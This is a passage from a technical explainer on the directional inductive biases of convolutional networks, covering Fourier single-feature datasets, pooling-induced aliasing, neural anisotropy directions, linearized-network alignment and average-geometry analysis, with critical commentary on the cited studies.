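x = εyv + w, with w ~ N(0, σ²(I − vvᵀ)).

The unit vector v is the discriminative direction. The noise w has standard deviation σ in every direction perpendicular to v and no component along v. The researchers took v from the Fourier basis, a set of mutually perpendicular waves that each fit a whole number of cycles into the picture's height and width. For pictures of this size, the basis has 514 cosine waves and 510 sine waves. The datasets are rotations of one another, so the task is equally hard in all of them. If a network does better on one wave than on another, the cause must be the network or its training.

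In the main experiment, ε was 1 and σ was 3, so the useful part of a picture has length 1 and the noise has length about 3√1023, or 96. The task is still easy, because the noise has no component along v. The label therefore equals v·x/ε exactly, a linear function of the pixels. In principle, 1,024 samples are enough to solve for its 1,024 weights, and each training set had 10,000.

The researchers trained four convolutional architectures on these datasets: the small LeNet, VGG-11, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. Training ran for 20 epochs with a step size that fell linearly from 0.5 and no penalty on large weights. All the networks except LeNet labelled nearly 100% of their training samples correctly. But on 10,000 new samples, accuracy depended strongly on which wave carried the label, and even the very large DenseNet-121 did well on only a few waves. Accuracy did not always fall as the frequency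 rose. Logistic regression labelled all the test samples correctly for every wave.

Less noise narrowed the differences. With no noise, the three larger networks did well on every wave, and their accuracy fell as σ grew. LeNet failed on a few waves even without noise. Overfitting cannot explain this failure, because a dataset without noise contains only two distinct pictures, εv and −εv, and the test pictures are the same two.

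At σ = 0.5, where the noise is weak, the networks also needed far more steps to reach a small training loss on some waves than on others.

As a control, the researchers replaced the waves with the axes of a random rotation and retrained two of the convolutional networks. The networks' accuracy was about the same for most of these directions. As with the margins, the networks' preference for some directions shows up with the waves but not with random axes, though the preferred directions may not be exactly the waves.

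The researchers did not tune the training settings, and they ask readers to compare directions with each other rather than rely on the exact accuracies. Longer training or a different step size might narrow some of the gaps between directions.

### Why logistic regression has no favourite direction

Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) explain in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* why orientation doesn't affect the average performance of logistic regression and fully connected networks. Each unit in the first layer computes a product w·x. If we rotate every picture and the starting weights in the same way, these products don't change, so neither do the network's outputs and errors. Each training step changes w by a combination of the input pictures, so this change rotates too, and the products stay the same throughout training. Gaussian starting weights have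 the same distribution after a rotation, so on average the network must do equally well on rotated data, whatever its depth or width.

The argument covers SGD with momentum and the usual penalty on squared weights, but not Adam, which uses a separate step size for each weight and so treats individual input coordinates as special. It also fails for convolutional networks, because a filter that covers a few neighbouring pixels cannot rotate into an arbitrary pattern over the whole image.

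Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 500 units. As expected from the argument, it had perfect test accuracy in every direction they tried, at the same noise level at which the convolutional networks failed.

Treating all directions alike can require many more training samples on other tasks. Li and colleagues construct a task on d input numbers for which any rotation-symmetric training method needs a number of samples proportional to d², while a convolutional network needs a fixed number for any d. The label depends on whether the first or the second half of the input numbers has the larger sum of squares. This suits a convolutional network because it applies the same operation at many positions.

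Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, calculate how much a convolutional network gains on a task that suits it by comparing it with a locally connected network, which looks at the same windows of the input but has a separate filter for each. Both learn to imitate a third, convolutional network. If the P positions in the input are uncorrelated, the convolutional network follows the same learning curve exactly P times faster. Correlations between positions, which are strong in photographs, can shrink this advantage. In their model, shifting the input does not change the correct answer. The Fourier task lacks this symmetry, which matters for the role of pooling.

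### How pooling mixes frequencies

Convolutional networks shrink their feature maps from earlier to later layers. A pooling layer does this by replacing each small block of values with its average or maximum. Average pooling with stride S is equivalent to smoothing the signal with an averaging filter and then keeping every S-th value.

Keeping only some of the values makes different waves indistinguishable. Take a row of 128 numbers and keep every fourth, which leaves 32. A wave of frequency ℓ completes ℓ cycles over the row. At the n-th remaining position, the wave of frequency ℓ + 32 has the value

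cos(2π(ℓ + 32)·4n/128) = cos(2πℓ·4n/128 + 2πn) = cos(2πℓ·4n/128),

which is the same as the value of the wave of frequency ℓ. The waves of frequency ℓ + 64 and ℓ + 96 also coincide with it. This folding of frequencies onto each other is called aliasing.

In general, let D be the number of inputs and M = D/S the number of outputs. Write x̂ for the input's Fourier coefficients and m̂ for the strength with which the smoothing filter passes each frequency. The output's coefficient at frequency t is then

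ẑ[t] = (1/√S) Σ m̂[t + kM] x̂[t + kM], summed over k = 0, …, S − 1,

where frequencies wrap around after D. Each output frequency is a weighted sum of S input frequencies.

Now suppose that the wave of frequency ℓ carries the label. Its own coefficient contains no noise, because the noise is perpendicular to it. After pooling, the signal appears at a single output frequency, mixed with the noise from the S − 1 other frequencies that fold onto the same place. The best possible classifier can only look at this one coefficient and check its sign. Theorem 1 of *Neural Anisotropy Directions* gives its accuracy as

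The expression is 1 − Q( (√2 ε / 2σ) γ(ℓ) ), where γ²(ℓ) = S |m̂[ℓ]|² / Σ |m̂[ℓ + kM]|² and the sum in the denominator runs over k = 1, …, S − 1.

Here Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t, and γ measures how strongly the filter passes the useful frequency relative to the competing frequencies.

For 128 inputs, stride 4 and a filter that averages four neighbours, the filter's squared strength at frequency ℓ is

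|m̂[ℓ]|² = sin²(πℓ/32) / (16 sin²(πℓ/128)).

It equals 1 at frequency 0. The squared strengths of any four frequencies that fold together add up to 1, so the smaller the squared strength of the useful frequency, the larger the total for the other three. The table follows from the theorem.

| Frequency of the useful wave | Its squared strength | Its competitors' total | γ | Best accuracy, ε/σ = 1 | Best accuracy, ε/σ = 1/3 |
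|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | ∞ | 100% | 100% |
| 16 | 0.427 | 0.573 | 1.73 | 89% | 66% |
| 32 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 48 | 0.073 | 0.927 | 0.56 | 65% | 55% |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The last column uses the noise level of the main experiment. At frequencies 32 and 64, each block of four contains whole cycles of the wave, so averaging over the block removes the signal completely.

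The percentages are less reliable than the pattern. The paper's supplement restates the theorem without the √2, although its proof ends with it. Without the √2, the percentages at ε = σ would be 81% at frequency 16 and 61% at frequency 48. The smaller constant is generally correct for real-valued waves at stride 4, because such a wave splits its signal between the frequency ℓ and its mirror image D − ℓ. The factor S also doesn't belong in γ, because the pooling formula scales signal and noise by the same 1/√S, which should cancel. The printed constant agrees with that formula only at stride 4.

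Frequencies 16 and 48 each fold onto the same output as their own mirror image, so the accuracy at these frequencies also depends on where the wave's crests fall. A wave of frequency 16 repeats every eight positions and can be placed so that every block of four averages to zero.

### Whether a network can filter before it pools

The theorem applies to a pooling layer that receives the raw input. In a real network, convolutions come first and could remove the competing frequencies before pooling mixes them with the signal. *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2021) suggests that networks may learn filters that do this if the filters cover enough pixels. Small filters separate nearby frequencies only crudely.

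Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, generated images of 32 by 32 pixels, each containing a single wave pattern with a little noise, and trained networks to recognise which of 400 frequencies the wave had. A 20-layer residual network reached 99.2% accuracy. Aliasing still affected more than half of the frequency components just after its downsampling steps, so the network had evidently not learned to filter before downsampling.

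Adding channels, the parallel internal pictures that different filters produce, improved accuracy when the noise was stronger, but adding layers did not. Ribeiro and Schön suspect that the channels mix the frequencies differently, which would let later layers recover the original frequencies. In a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet, aliasing affected about half of the components, and its extent was almost the same in images the network labelled correctly as in those it labelled incorrectly.

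So aliasing inside a network does not by itself destroy the information about frequency. But this result hardly tests the case in the theorem. In Ribeiro and Schön's pictures, one strong wave stands out against weak noise. In the Fourier datasets, the useful wave is weak and all the other frequencies are full of noise, so filtering before pooling can help a network much more.

### Uneven training speed

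Even a network that could filter perfectly might learn to do so faster for some frequencies than for others. To study this separately, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues analysed a simple linear model in which x is already a list of Fourier coefficients:

f(x) = θᵀA(m ⊙ φ ⊙ x).

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The list φ has one trainable weight per frequency and stands for all the convolutional layers before pooling. The fixed list m is the smoothing filter, and the matrix A folds D frequencies into M. The list θ contains the trainable weights of the last layer. The useful signal, εy, is at frequency ℓ, and this time the noise covers every frequency, including ℓ.

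This model can avoid aliasing completely by setting φ[ℓ] to 1/m[ℓ] and all the other entries of φ to zero. The best achievable accuracy is therefore the same for every ℓ at which m[ℓ] is not zero, so any difference between those frequencies must come from training.

Lemma 1 describes the curvature of the loss at the start of training. For a squared-error loss, and for θ and φ drawn from Gaussian distributions with mean zero, the average matrix of second derivatives with respect to φ is

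2ε²σ_θ² m²[ℓ] diag(e_ℓ) + 2σ²σ_θ² diag(m²),

where σ_θ is the standard deviation of the entries of θ, and diag(e_ℓ) is zero except for a 1 at position ℓ. The left-hand term comes from the signal and affects a single weight, φ[ℓ]. The right-hand term comes from the noise and affects the weights of all the frequencies that the filter passes. (By the definition of A, both terms should also be divided by S, which changes nothing below.)

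Curvature determines how quickly gradient descent can learn. Along a direction with curvature h, a step of size η multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηh. If η is larger than 2/h, the error grows, so the direction with the largest curvature limits the step size for all of them. A weight with much smaller curvature then needs many steps. The paper summarises this in the ratio of the signal's curvature to the largest noise curvature:

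ζ(ℓ) = ε² m²[ℓ] / (σ² max m²).

When ζ is much larger than 1, training quickly finds the useful frequency. When ζ is about 1 or less, the noise directions limit the step size and training is slow.

With the four-point filter and ε = σ, ζ is 1 at frequency 0, 0.43 at frequency 16 and 0.07 at frequency 48. Learning a feature at frequency 48 should therefore take about six times as many steps as at frequency 16. In the main experiment, where ε/σ was 1/3, these values of ζ are all nine times smaller. The researchers also trained the linear model itself, with 128 frequencies and stride 4, and its training loss fell at a speed that depended on ℓ.

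Slow learning can lead to poor test accuracy, because a network that is slow to learn the useful wave may first fit the labels using noise at frequencies it learns quickly. This matches the paper's explanation that a network able to fit the data in many ways learns solutions along its favoured directions, and generalises only if the useful wave is one of those directions. The lemma does not prove this, because it covers only the average curvature at random starting weights in a linear model and does not cover how the curvature changes during training.

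### Removing the pooling layers

Both effects imply that a network without pooling should treat the waves more evenly. The researchers removed the pooling layers, adjusted the fully connected layers to fit, and retrained the networks on the same datasets. Accuracy became more even across the waves, and test accuracy improved. Removing pooling adds weights, which lets a network memorise more, so the size of the original networks does not by itself explain their overfitting.

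The control covers less than the opening experiment. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Neural Anisotropy Directions* (2020), one referee described the control as covering LeNet and ResNet-18, and asked whether a network that shrinks images only with strided convolutions would also be free of the effect. Such convolutions compute an output at, for example, every second position, which folds frequencies just as pooling does. The authors replied that, in preliminary experiments, striding, padding, skip connections and filter size could also strongly affect a network's directional bias.

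Pooling also discards information about position, an effect that neither the theorem nor the lemma addresses. Reversing the sign of a wave is the same as moving it by half a cycle. On a 32 by 32 grid, for every wave except the uniform grey one, some whole-pixel shift with wraparound at the edges turns v into −v. The shifted noise is still perpendicular to v and has the same distribution, so the shift turns the positive class into exactly the negative class. A network whose output did not change under such shifts would score 50% on new samples for every wave but the uniform one, however much data it trained on.

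The convolutional network that Mori and Weber analysed has this property because it adds up its responses over all positions. Ordinary image classifiers have it only partly, because they do not wrap images around and their strides and edges let through some information about position. A layer that averages over the whole image just before the output brings them closer to having the property.

Results on the two wave tasks fit this explanation. In Ribeiro and Schön's task, the class was the wave's frequency and each wave had a random position, so a shift never changed the label. Their residual networks outperformed fully connected ones. In the Fourier datasets, a shift can reverse the label, and the fully connected network did better. The two studies also differ in noise and in the number of classes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

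Shift invariance cannot fully explain the preference for certain waves either. In *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, a ResNet-18 with enough training samples reached perfect test accuracy whichever direction separated the classes, which a fully invariant network could not do. The paper does not report a test that separates the explanations, but an experimenter could keep every downsampling step and replace the final averaging with a fully connected layer that has separate weights for each position. If the preference then disappeared, the loss of position would be the main cause.

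### From accuracy to the distance of the boundary

The Fourier experiment measures accuracy on new samples, not margins, but the two are related. As in the earlier synthetic data, moving a test sample by the distance between the classes, 2ε along v, gives a typical sample of the other class. If a network labels both samples correctly, its boundary lies between them. A network with test accuracy a does this for at least a fraction 2a − 1 of the samples, so an accuracy of 95% guarantees that the boundary lies within 2ε in the direction v for at least 90% of samples.

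When test accuracy is near 50%, the guarantee does not constrain how far the boundary lies along v, and only measuring the margin could show whether it is near or far. The network has used noise to fit its training samples, so its boundary separates them mainly in directions that carry no information about the label.

Even so, the experiment weakens the claim that the data alone determine where boundaries form. The data contain a feature as perfect as the one the fully connected network found earlier, though much fainter relative to the noise. For many orientations, large convolutional networks use this feature only when there is little noise or a great deal of data. The architecture therefore matters most when there are too few samples to rule out the noise.

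Aliasing may affect the distance to the boundary more directly, but the evidence is mixed. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022) cites earlier work that found aliasing in convolutional networks to be closely related to their robustness. It proposes a pooling layer that subsamples without aliasing and reports that this layer prevents catastrophic overfitting in FGSM training. Ribeiro and Schön attacked their ImageNet network with 100 steps of PGD and found that aliasing increased only slightly, too little in their view for it to be the main weakness that the attack exploits. Both findings can be true, since aliasing during training may make a network's boundary fragile even if a later attack hardly changes the amount of aliasing.

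The Fourier waves were also a convenient choice of directions, and an architecture may be biased toward other patterns. Searching for these patterns by training a network on thousands of datasets would be very slow, and the same paper proposes a way to compute them without training.

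## Finding an architecture's preferred directions before training

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues defined an architecture's neural anisotropy directions (NADs) as D mutually perpendicular unit vectors u₁, …, u_D in the input space, ordered from most to least preferred by the network for separating data. The definition does not rely on Fourier waves or any other fixed basis. The researchers compute these directions from networks with random weights.

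### Two points and a random network

Take an input x with label +1 and a second input x + v with label −1. Let f be the network's single output and θ its weights. The network separates the two points well if its outputs for them are far apart, which the paper measures with

q(v) = (f(x) − f(x + v))².

For a short v, the difference in output is approximately v·∇ₓf, where ∇ₓf is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Hence q(v) ≈ (v·∇ₓf)². The gradient of one random network depends on its particular weights, but an average over many random draws depends only on the architecture and on the distribution of the starting weights:

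average of q(v) ≈ vᵀCv, with C = E_θ[∇ₓf ∇ₓfᵀ].

The matrix C is the gradient covariance. Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, call it the average geometry and also follow it through training. The eigenvector of C with the largest eigenvalue gives the largest average of q among all unit vectors. Each later eigenvector, in order of decreasing eigenvalue, gives the largest average among unit vectors perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues use this ordered list to approximate the NADs.

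They offer two reasons why random networks should predict what trained networks prefer. One is that good solutions are rare in some directions. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average, and here it gives

P(q(v) ≥ η) ≤ vᵀCv / η, approximately.

If vᵀCv is 0.001 and η is 1, at most one random network in a thousand separates the two points by that much. Weights that separate data along v are then rare, so they should be harder to reach by training. Such weights could also be rare when vᵀCv is large, because a few networks with very steep slopes could raise the average while most networks had almost no slope. The bound also applies to random weights, and gradient descent does not pick weights at random.

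The other reason concerns speed. Let M be the matrix of mixed second derivatives, which contains the rate at which each weight changes each input slope. One step of training changes q(v) at a rate that depends on the length of its gradient with respect to the weights. The average length is at most

2 √(vᵀCv) · √(E_θ‖Mv‖²).

Training therefore starts slowly if random networks have little slope along v, or if changing the weights hardly changes that slope. The second factor suggests another candidate for the NADs, the right singular vectors of M. These are input directions ordered by how strongly the weights can affect the slope along them. They need not match the eigenvectors of C, but the researchers found that the two sets were very similar for most networks.

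### The linear pooling model as a worked case

The linear model of pooling, f(x) = θᵀA(m ⊙ φ ⊙ x), is simple enough to solve by hand. The slope of its output with respect to Fourier coefficient i is

(1/√S) · m[i] · φ[i] · θ[i′],

where m is the smoothing filter, S the stride and i′ the output position onto which frequency i folds. The entry of C for two different frequencies i and j contains the average of φ[i]φ[j], which is zero for independent weights with mean zero. Only the diagonal remains, and its entries are σ_φ²σ_θ²m²[i]/S. (The paper leaves out the S, which does not change the order.) The eigenvectors are therefore single frequencies, and their order follows the squared strength of the smoothing filter.

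With the filter that averages four neighbours, frequency 48 therefore ranks above frequency 32, which the filter removes completely. The matrix M gives the same order, as did the earlier analyses of lost information and training speed. Those analyses used the data and the loss, which the gradient covariance doesn't require.

C also has a closed form for two fully connected models, logistic regression and a network with one hidden layer and no biases. In both cases, C is a multiple of the identity matrix, so all directions have the same eigenvalue and the architecture has no preferred directions. This agrees with the rotation argument of Li and colleagues.

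### The procedure for real networks

For deep convolutional networks, the researchers estimate C by sampling.

1. Fix an architecture, its usual distribution of starting weights, an input x, a number of repetitions T and a step length h.
2. Draw a set of random weights.
3. For each of the D input numbers, compute the output with that number raised by h and with it lowered by h. Subtract the second output from the first and divide by 2h.
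4. Store the resulting list of D slopes, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are T lists.
5. Apply principal component analysis to the lists. This finds the perpendicular directions along which they vary most, in descending order.

The procedure uses no training data. For a grey picture of 32 by 32 pixels, each draw of the weights takes 2,048 evaluations of the network. Backpropagation would compute the gradient in a single pass, but the researchers got meaningful results only with finite differences and a step length of h = 100, far larger than ordinary pixel values. They suspect that a long step captures the coarse shape of the function and hides local fluctuations, but they did not settle the question. The theory relies on a short v and a local slope, so it does not fully justify using such a long step.

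They also computed directions from M. For a large network, M can have more than a trillion entries, which requires an iterative method, and the entries are very small. The results were noisier, though the first few directions had similar Fourier patterns.

### What the directions look like and how accuracy follows them

Each architecture has its own set of NADs. A ResNet-18's NADs look like combs of spikes when plotted by frequency, so each one combines many waves. A DenseNet-121's NADs are not ordered from low to high frequency. The first few NADs of each network consist of waves on which that network scored well in the Fourier experiment.

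The researchers then repeated the single-feature task with the NADs in place of the waves, keeping the signal and noise the same. The convolutional networks' accuracy on new samples fell steadily as the index of the useful NAD rose, whereas it had not fallen steadily with frequency in the Fourier experiment. Accuracy dropped earlier and more sharply in networks whose eigenvalues decayed faster. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, the best of these networks on ImageNet, had the strongest bias.

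For the fully connected network, which had shown no preference among directions, the estimated eigenvalues still declined a little. The researchers attribute this to the finite number of gradient samples, which is plausible. Even if all directions were equal, estimating a 1,024-dimensional covariance from 10,000 Gaussian samples would give eigenvalues from about 0.46 to 1.74 times the true value. Differences in rank between NADs with similar eigenvalues may therefore be due to sampling error.

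Networks can learn late NADs, but with difficulty. In noise settings where LeNet and ResNet-18 reached nearly 100% test accuracy for every NAD, both took much longer to reach a small training loss when the classes differed along a late NAD. In the noisier setting, they needed more training samples for late NADs than for early ones.

The paper does not analyse how each layer contributes to the NADs. Its conclusions mostly cover data that a classifier can separate perfectly, particularly linearly separable data without wrong labels. Two experiments with CIFAR-10 go beyond the linear case.

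### A faint label signal at different ranks

In the first, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues planted a signal in the CIFAR-10 training pictures. Along a chosen direction, they replaced a picture's own content with +0.05 or −0.05 according to its class. One direction can encode two classes this way, so ten classes need five directions. Two consecutive NADs in each of the three colour channels provide six. The change is tiny, but in principle it lets a network fit the training labels without learning anything about photographs. (The published formula alters only the direction assigned to a picture's own class. To make the classes linearly separable by the signal alone, the pictures' content in the other signal directions would have to be removed too, or be very small.)

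The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on the altered images and tested it on the ordinary test set, which lacks the signal. Test accuracy was very low when the signal was on the first NADs, but when it was on the last ones, the network classified ordinary images almost as well as if it had been trained without the signal. They suggest that training finds the solution that uses the lowest NAD indices, so a signal at a given rank would hide all useful features at later ranks, while the network would still learn the earlier ones.

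However, the test score depends both on what the network learned about photographs and on the natural content along the signal directions. Ordinary test pictures have this content, but the training pictures lacked it. If photographs vary more along the first NADs than along the last, the content could overwhelm a signal of 0.05 and cause even a network that had learned a good deal about photographs to mislabel them. Erasing this content from the test pictures as well would separate the two effects.

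In a follow-up, *A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by putting the competing features in separate channels of two-channel images. Each channel contained its own single-feature dataset, and both features predicted the label perfectly. The signal had size 1 in the first channel and 0.5 in the second, with noise of standard deviation 1 in both. They blanked out one channel at a time to find out which one a trained ResNet-18 used, and plotted its decision boundary in the plane of the two useful directions.

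The boundary with the largest possible margin uses both features, with weights in the ratio two to one, and lies √1.25 ≈ 1.12 from the class centres. When both useful directions were among the first NADs, the network's boundary was close to this one. For many other pairs, the network used only the channel whose direction had the lower NAD index, and its boundary ran parallel to the other direction. If a network uses only the second channel, its boundary is just 0.5 from the class centres along that channel's useful direction, and moving along the first channel's direction never changes the predicted label. Both features are always present in the data, so here the architecture determines the direction in which the boundary is close. A fully connected network placed its boundary in roughly the same way for every pair.

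The researchers also sorted CIFAR-10 photographs into two groups of five classes and added a fourth channel with a linearly separable signal. A fully connected network always used the signal. LeNet and ResNet-18 used only the signal when it lay along one of the first few NADs, and only the photographs when it lay along a late one, even though the photographs gave a worse test accuracy. This contradicts the finding by Shah and colleagues that networks always choose the feature with the simplest boundary. The NAD rank at which the switch occurs has little meaning, because the researchers set the noise level for each network to make the switch clear.

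### Reversing photographs in the NAD basis

In the second CIFAR-10 experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reversed the order of each picture's NAD coefficients. If U is the matrix with the NADs as columns, a picture x becomes

x′ = U · flip(Uᵀx).

Reversing the order of a picture's content along the NADs moves content along the first NAD to the last, and vice versa. This preserves all distances and loses no information. Several convolutional networks trained with the same settings on the original and the reversed pictures reached about 0% training error on both, but their test accuracy was much lower on the reversed pictures. There, the networks had fitted the training set with features that did not carry over to new pictures.

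Swapping low and high frequencies in the DCT basis is just as reversible, yet it had cost networks trained on CIFAR-10 at most 2 points, with a similar training schedule. The reason probably lies in what the DCT swap does to a pattern. On a row of N pixels, it turns pattern k into pattern N − 1 − k, and

cos(π(N − 1 − k)(n + ½)/N) = (−1)ⁿ sin(π(k + 1)(n + ½)/N).

A slowly changing pattern thus becomes another slowly changing pattern with its sign flipped at every other pixel. A small convolutional filter can compensate by alternating the signs of its weights. The swap moves the information to the other end of the spectrum but largely keeps the local structure that convolutional networks exploit. Reversing the NADs may not keep this structure, because a NAD can mix many frequencies.

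The small drop in accuracy after the DCT swap is therefore weak evidence that the architecture hardly matters. If the images in the margin study had been reversed in the NAD basis instead, it would have been much harder to attribute the boundary to the data alone.

The reversal experiment shows that photographs in their usual orientation suit convolutional networks far better than reversed ones do. It is less clear how much of the loss in accuracy comes from the ranking of the NADs and how much from the loss of local structure. A random rotation in pixel space would also destroy local structure, so it would be a useful control, but the paper does not report how much accuracy the networks lose on randomly rotated photographs.

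### The same ranking from linearized networks

The 2020 argument for the NADs relied on bounds, which left their link to training loose. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, gave a firmer derivation for an approximate version of a network. If the weights stay close to their starting values θ₀, the network behaves approximately like

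f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀)·∇_θ f(x; θ₀).

This linearized network is a linear function of the weights, though still a non-linear function of the input. Its behaviour in training depends on a similarity measure between inputs, the neural tangent kernel, which is the product ∇_θ f(x)·∇_θ f(x′) at the starting weights. Kernel theory links how hard a target function t(x) is to learn to its alignment with the kernel,

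α(t) = ‖E[t(x) ∇_θ f(x)]‖².

Low alignment implies a weak guarantee of accuracy on new data. High alignment usually goes with a strong one but does not ensure it.

Suppose that the target is a linear function, t(x) = u·x, and that the inputs are standard Gaussian. Stein's lemma states that the average of x·h(x) equals the average gradient of h for such inputs. Applying it to each entry of ∇_θ f gives

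α(t) = ‖E[M] u‖²,

where M is again the matrix of mixed second derivatives. The directions in order of alignment are therefore the right singular vectors of the average M, one of the two candidates from 2020. In the linearized setting, the NADs follow from a standard theory of learning.

The researchers tested NADs computed this way on the single-feature task, with 10,000 training samples and signal and noise both of size 1. Convolutional networks and their linearized versions both did better on early NADs than on late ones. The real networks were clearly more accurate than the linearized ones, although the tasks were designed around the linearized versions. The approximation predicts which directions are harder, but not how accurate a network will be on them.

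On other tasks, the linearized versions were mostly more accurate than the real networks. The researchers relabelled CIFAR-10 pictures by the sign of the kernel's own eigenfunctions, the functions that the kernel ranks from easiest to hardest. The order of difficulty was the same for both kinds of model. The researchers trace the real networks' lower accuracy to changes in the kernel during training, which mostly increase its alignment with the training labels. For a ResNet-18 on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, the concentration of the labels on the kernel's 50 leading eigenvectors rose from 22.7% to 96.7%. This makes networks fit their training data much faster, but it can reduce accuracy on new data when the labels do not suit the architecture. Preferences computed from random weights can therefore predict the order in which directions become difficult, but the accuracy lost at each rank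 depends on training.

### The opposite ranking in generative models

A score-based generative model, also called a diffusion model, produces new pictures by removing noise step by step. Its network receives a noisy picture and returns a list of the same length, an estimate of the score, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability density. Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti (2026), in *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models*, adapted the NAD method to these networks. Since the output F(x, σ) is already a gradient, they replaced the input gradient in C with the output itself:

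G = E[F(x, σ) F(x, σ)ᵀ],

an average over random weights and noise levels σ. To estimate it, they drew a million random networks.

A convolutional network and a transformer were trained to generate 16 by 16 pictures from datasets that each varied along a single direction v. Both networks matched the true distribution best when v was an eigenvector of G with a small eigenvalue, and worst when the eigenvalue was large. Classifiers do best when the eigenvalue is large and worst when it is small.

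Floros and colleagues leave this contrast to future work and note that the two set-ups are not directly comparable. Their formula for the best possible score suggests one explanation. For a noisy picture x, the ideal output along v is the component of x in that direction times −1/(σ² + 1). In every perpendicular direction, the factor is −1/σ². At σ = 0.1, the factors are about −1 and −100. The network must therefore return much smaller outputs along v, the data's direction, than elsewhere, so an architecture whose outputs along v start small needs less correction during training. A classifier instead needs a steep slope along the direction that separates the classes.

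Their own linear analysis suggests that the cause is noise in the training steps. Ordinary gradient descent approaches the best solution at the same rate whichever eigenvector v lies along, except the one with the smallest eigenvalue. But when stochastic gradient descent is near the solution, the variance of its steps is proportional to the eigenvalue, which leaves a larger error for large eigenvalues. The errors followed this pattern in a five-dimensional simulation.

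Floros and colleagues also rotated real datasets before training so that the images' main directions of variation aligned with either the smallest or the largest eigenvalues of G. Aligning them with the smallest improved the match between generated and real images on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of face photographs. On MNIST in its usual orientation, a considerable share of the generated images contained no digit, and aligning the data with the largest eigenvalues produced too many 1s. The networks were small, and the researchers make no claim about large generative models, where other influences on training may matter more than the architecture's preferred directions.

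## Residual networks and curved boundaries in unfavourable directions

The tests of neural anisotropy directions mostly used classes that differ along a single direction, so a straight boundary could separate them. Movahedi and colleagues asked whether an architecture's directional biases also limit the curved boundaries it can learn, and whether those biases last through training.

In the motivating example, the two classes lie on concentric circles in a plane of the D-dimensional input space. Two perpendicular unit vectors, u₁ and u₂, span this plane, and the other D − 2 directions contain only independent Gaussian noise. No straight boundary separates the classes, but a curved one between the circles separates them perfectly.

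A fully connected network with one sufficiently wide hidden layer learns this boundary in any plane. ResNet-18 is a residual network (ResNet), a convolutional network whose blocks add their input to their output. It is much larger, but it seldom generalised when the plane was random. In the slides for their ICLR 2025 talk, Movahedi and colleagues make the stronger claim that a ResNet generalises only if the plane lies in a specific subspace.

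Two datasets share the same first axis u₁, which ResNet-18 favours. In one, ResNet-18 also favours u₂, and it found the circular boundary with different starting weights and different random batches of training data. In the other, ResNet-18 does not favour u₂. It missed the signal along u₂ and fitted its training labels with noise from directions it favours.

A classifier can partly separate the two circles using the favoured axis, u₁, alone. If the outer circle has twice the radius of the inner one, two thirds of the outer samples lie further out along u₁ than any inner sample. A classifier that used only u₁ could label these and all the inner samples correctly, reaching 83% accuracy. The remaining sixth of the samples requires u₂.

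### Average geometry and its evolution

To follow an architecture's preferences through training, the researchers computed the average geometry (the gradient covariance) for trained networks as well as random ones:

G_t = E[∇ₓf ∇ₓfᵀ].

The average in G_t is over many networks of one architecture, each trained for a time t with its own starting weights and batches, and over many probe inputs x from a Gaussian distribution. Below, G without a subscript is G_0, the value before training. As before, uᵀG_t u is the average squared slope of the score along a unit vector u, and the boundary tends to be close in directions where this slope is large.

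The squares are necessary because a random network is as likely to have a positive slope along u as a negative one, so the slopes themselves would average to zero in every direction.

G_t is also related to how sharply the loss curves around an input. If ℓ′ and ℓ″ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the score, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input is

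ℓ″ ∇ₓf ∇ₓfᵀ + ℓ′ ∇ₓ²f.

Movahedi and colleagues drop the second term because ℓ′ is close to zero once a network fits its data. This argument works for squared error, where ℓ″ is constant, but fails for the cross-entropy loss in their experiments, where ℓ″ shrinks as fast as ℓ′. The term can still be dropped for networks with ReLU units, which compute max(0, z), because these networks are piecewise linear and ∇ₓ²f is therefore zero almost everywhere.

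The average geometry evolution, Δ_t, is the rate at which G_t changes under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. By the product rule,

Δ_t = E[(M θ̇) ∇ₓfᵀ] + its transpose.

Here θ̇ is the rate at which training changes the weights, and M is the matrix of mixed second derivatives from the NAD analysis, so M θ̇ is the rate at which the input gradient changes.

### How data and architecture combine

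A linear model shows what to expect from this formula. Let f(x) = θ·(Ax), where the fixed matrix A represents the architecture and θ contains the trainable weights, which start as independent Gaussian numbers with variance σ². The slope with respect to the input is w = Aᵀθ, so the average geometry at the start is G = σ²AᵀA. Under gradient flow with a squared-error loss, the slope changes at the rate

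ẇ = (G/σ²)(b − Sw), with b = Σ y_μ x_μ and S = Σ x_μ x_μᵀ,

where both sums run over the training samples. S is the data covariance without the usual division by the number of samples. The starting slopes average to zero, so b drops out of the average of ẇwᵀ, and

Δ₀ = −(2/σ²) GSG.

The left G in this product appears because training can change the slope only through A, which weakens any change in an unfavoured direction. The right G comes from the slopes that the random network already has. When A does nothing, G is a multiple of the identity matrix and the change follows S alone. Movahedi and colleagues work out this special case as their first example.

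A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let G be diagonal with entries 1 and 0.1, so the architecture favours the first axis. Let S have the rows (1, 1) and (1, 4), so the data have four times as much variance along the second axis. Then GSG has the rows (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.04), and the geometry changes 25 times faster along the first axis than along the second. The data vary most in a direction 73° from the first axis, but the eigenvector of GSG with the largest eigenvalue is only 6° from that axis.

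### What the theorems prove

Theorem 3.1 concerns a fully connected network with one hidden layer of n ReLU units:

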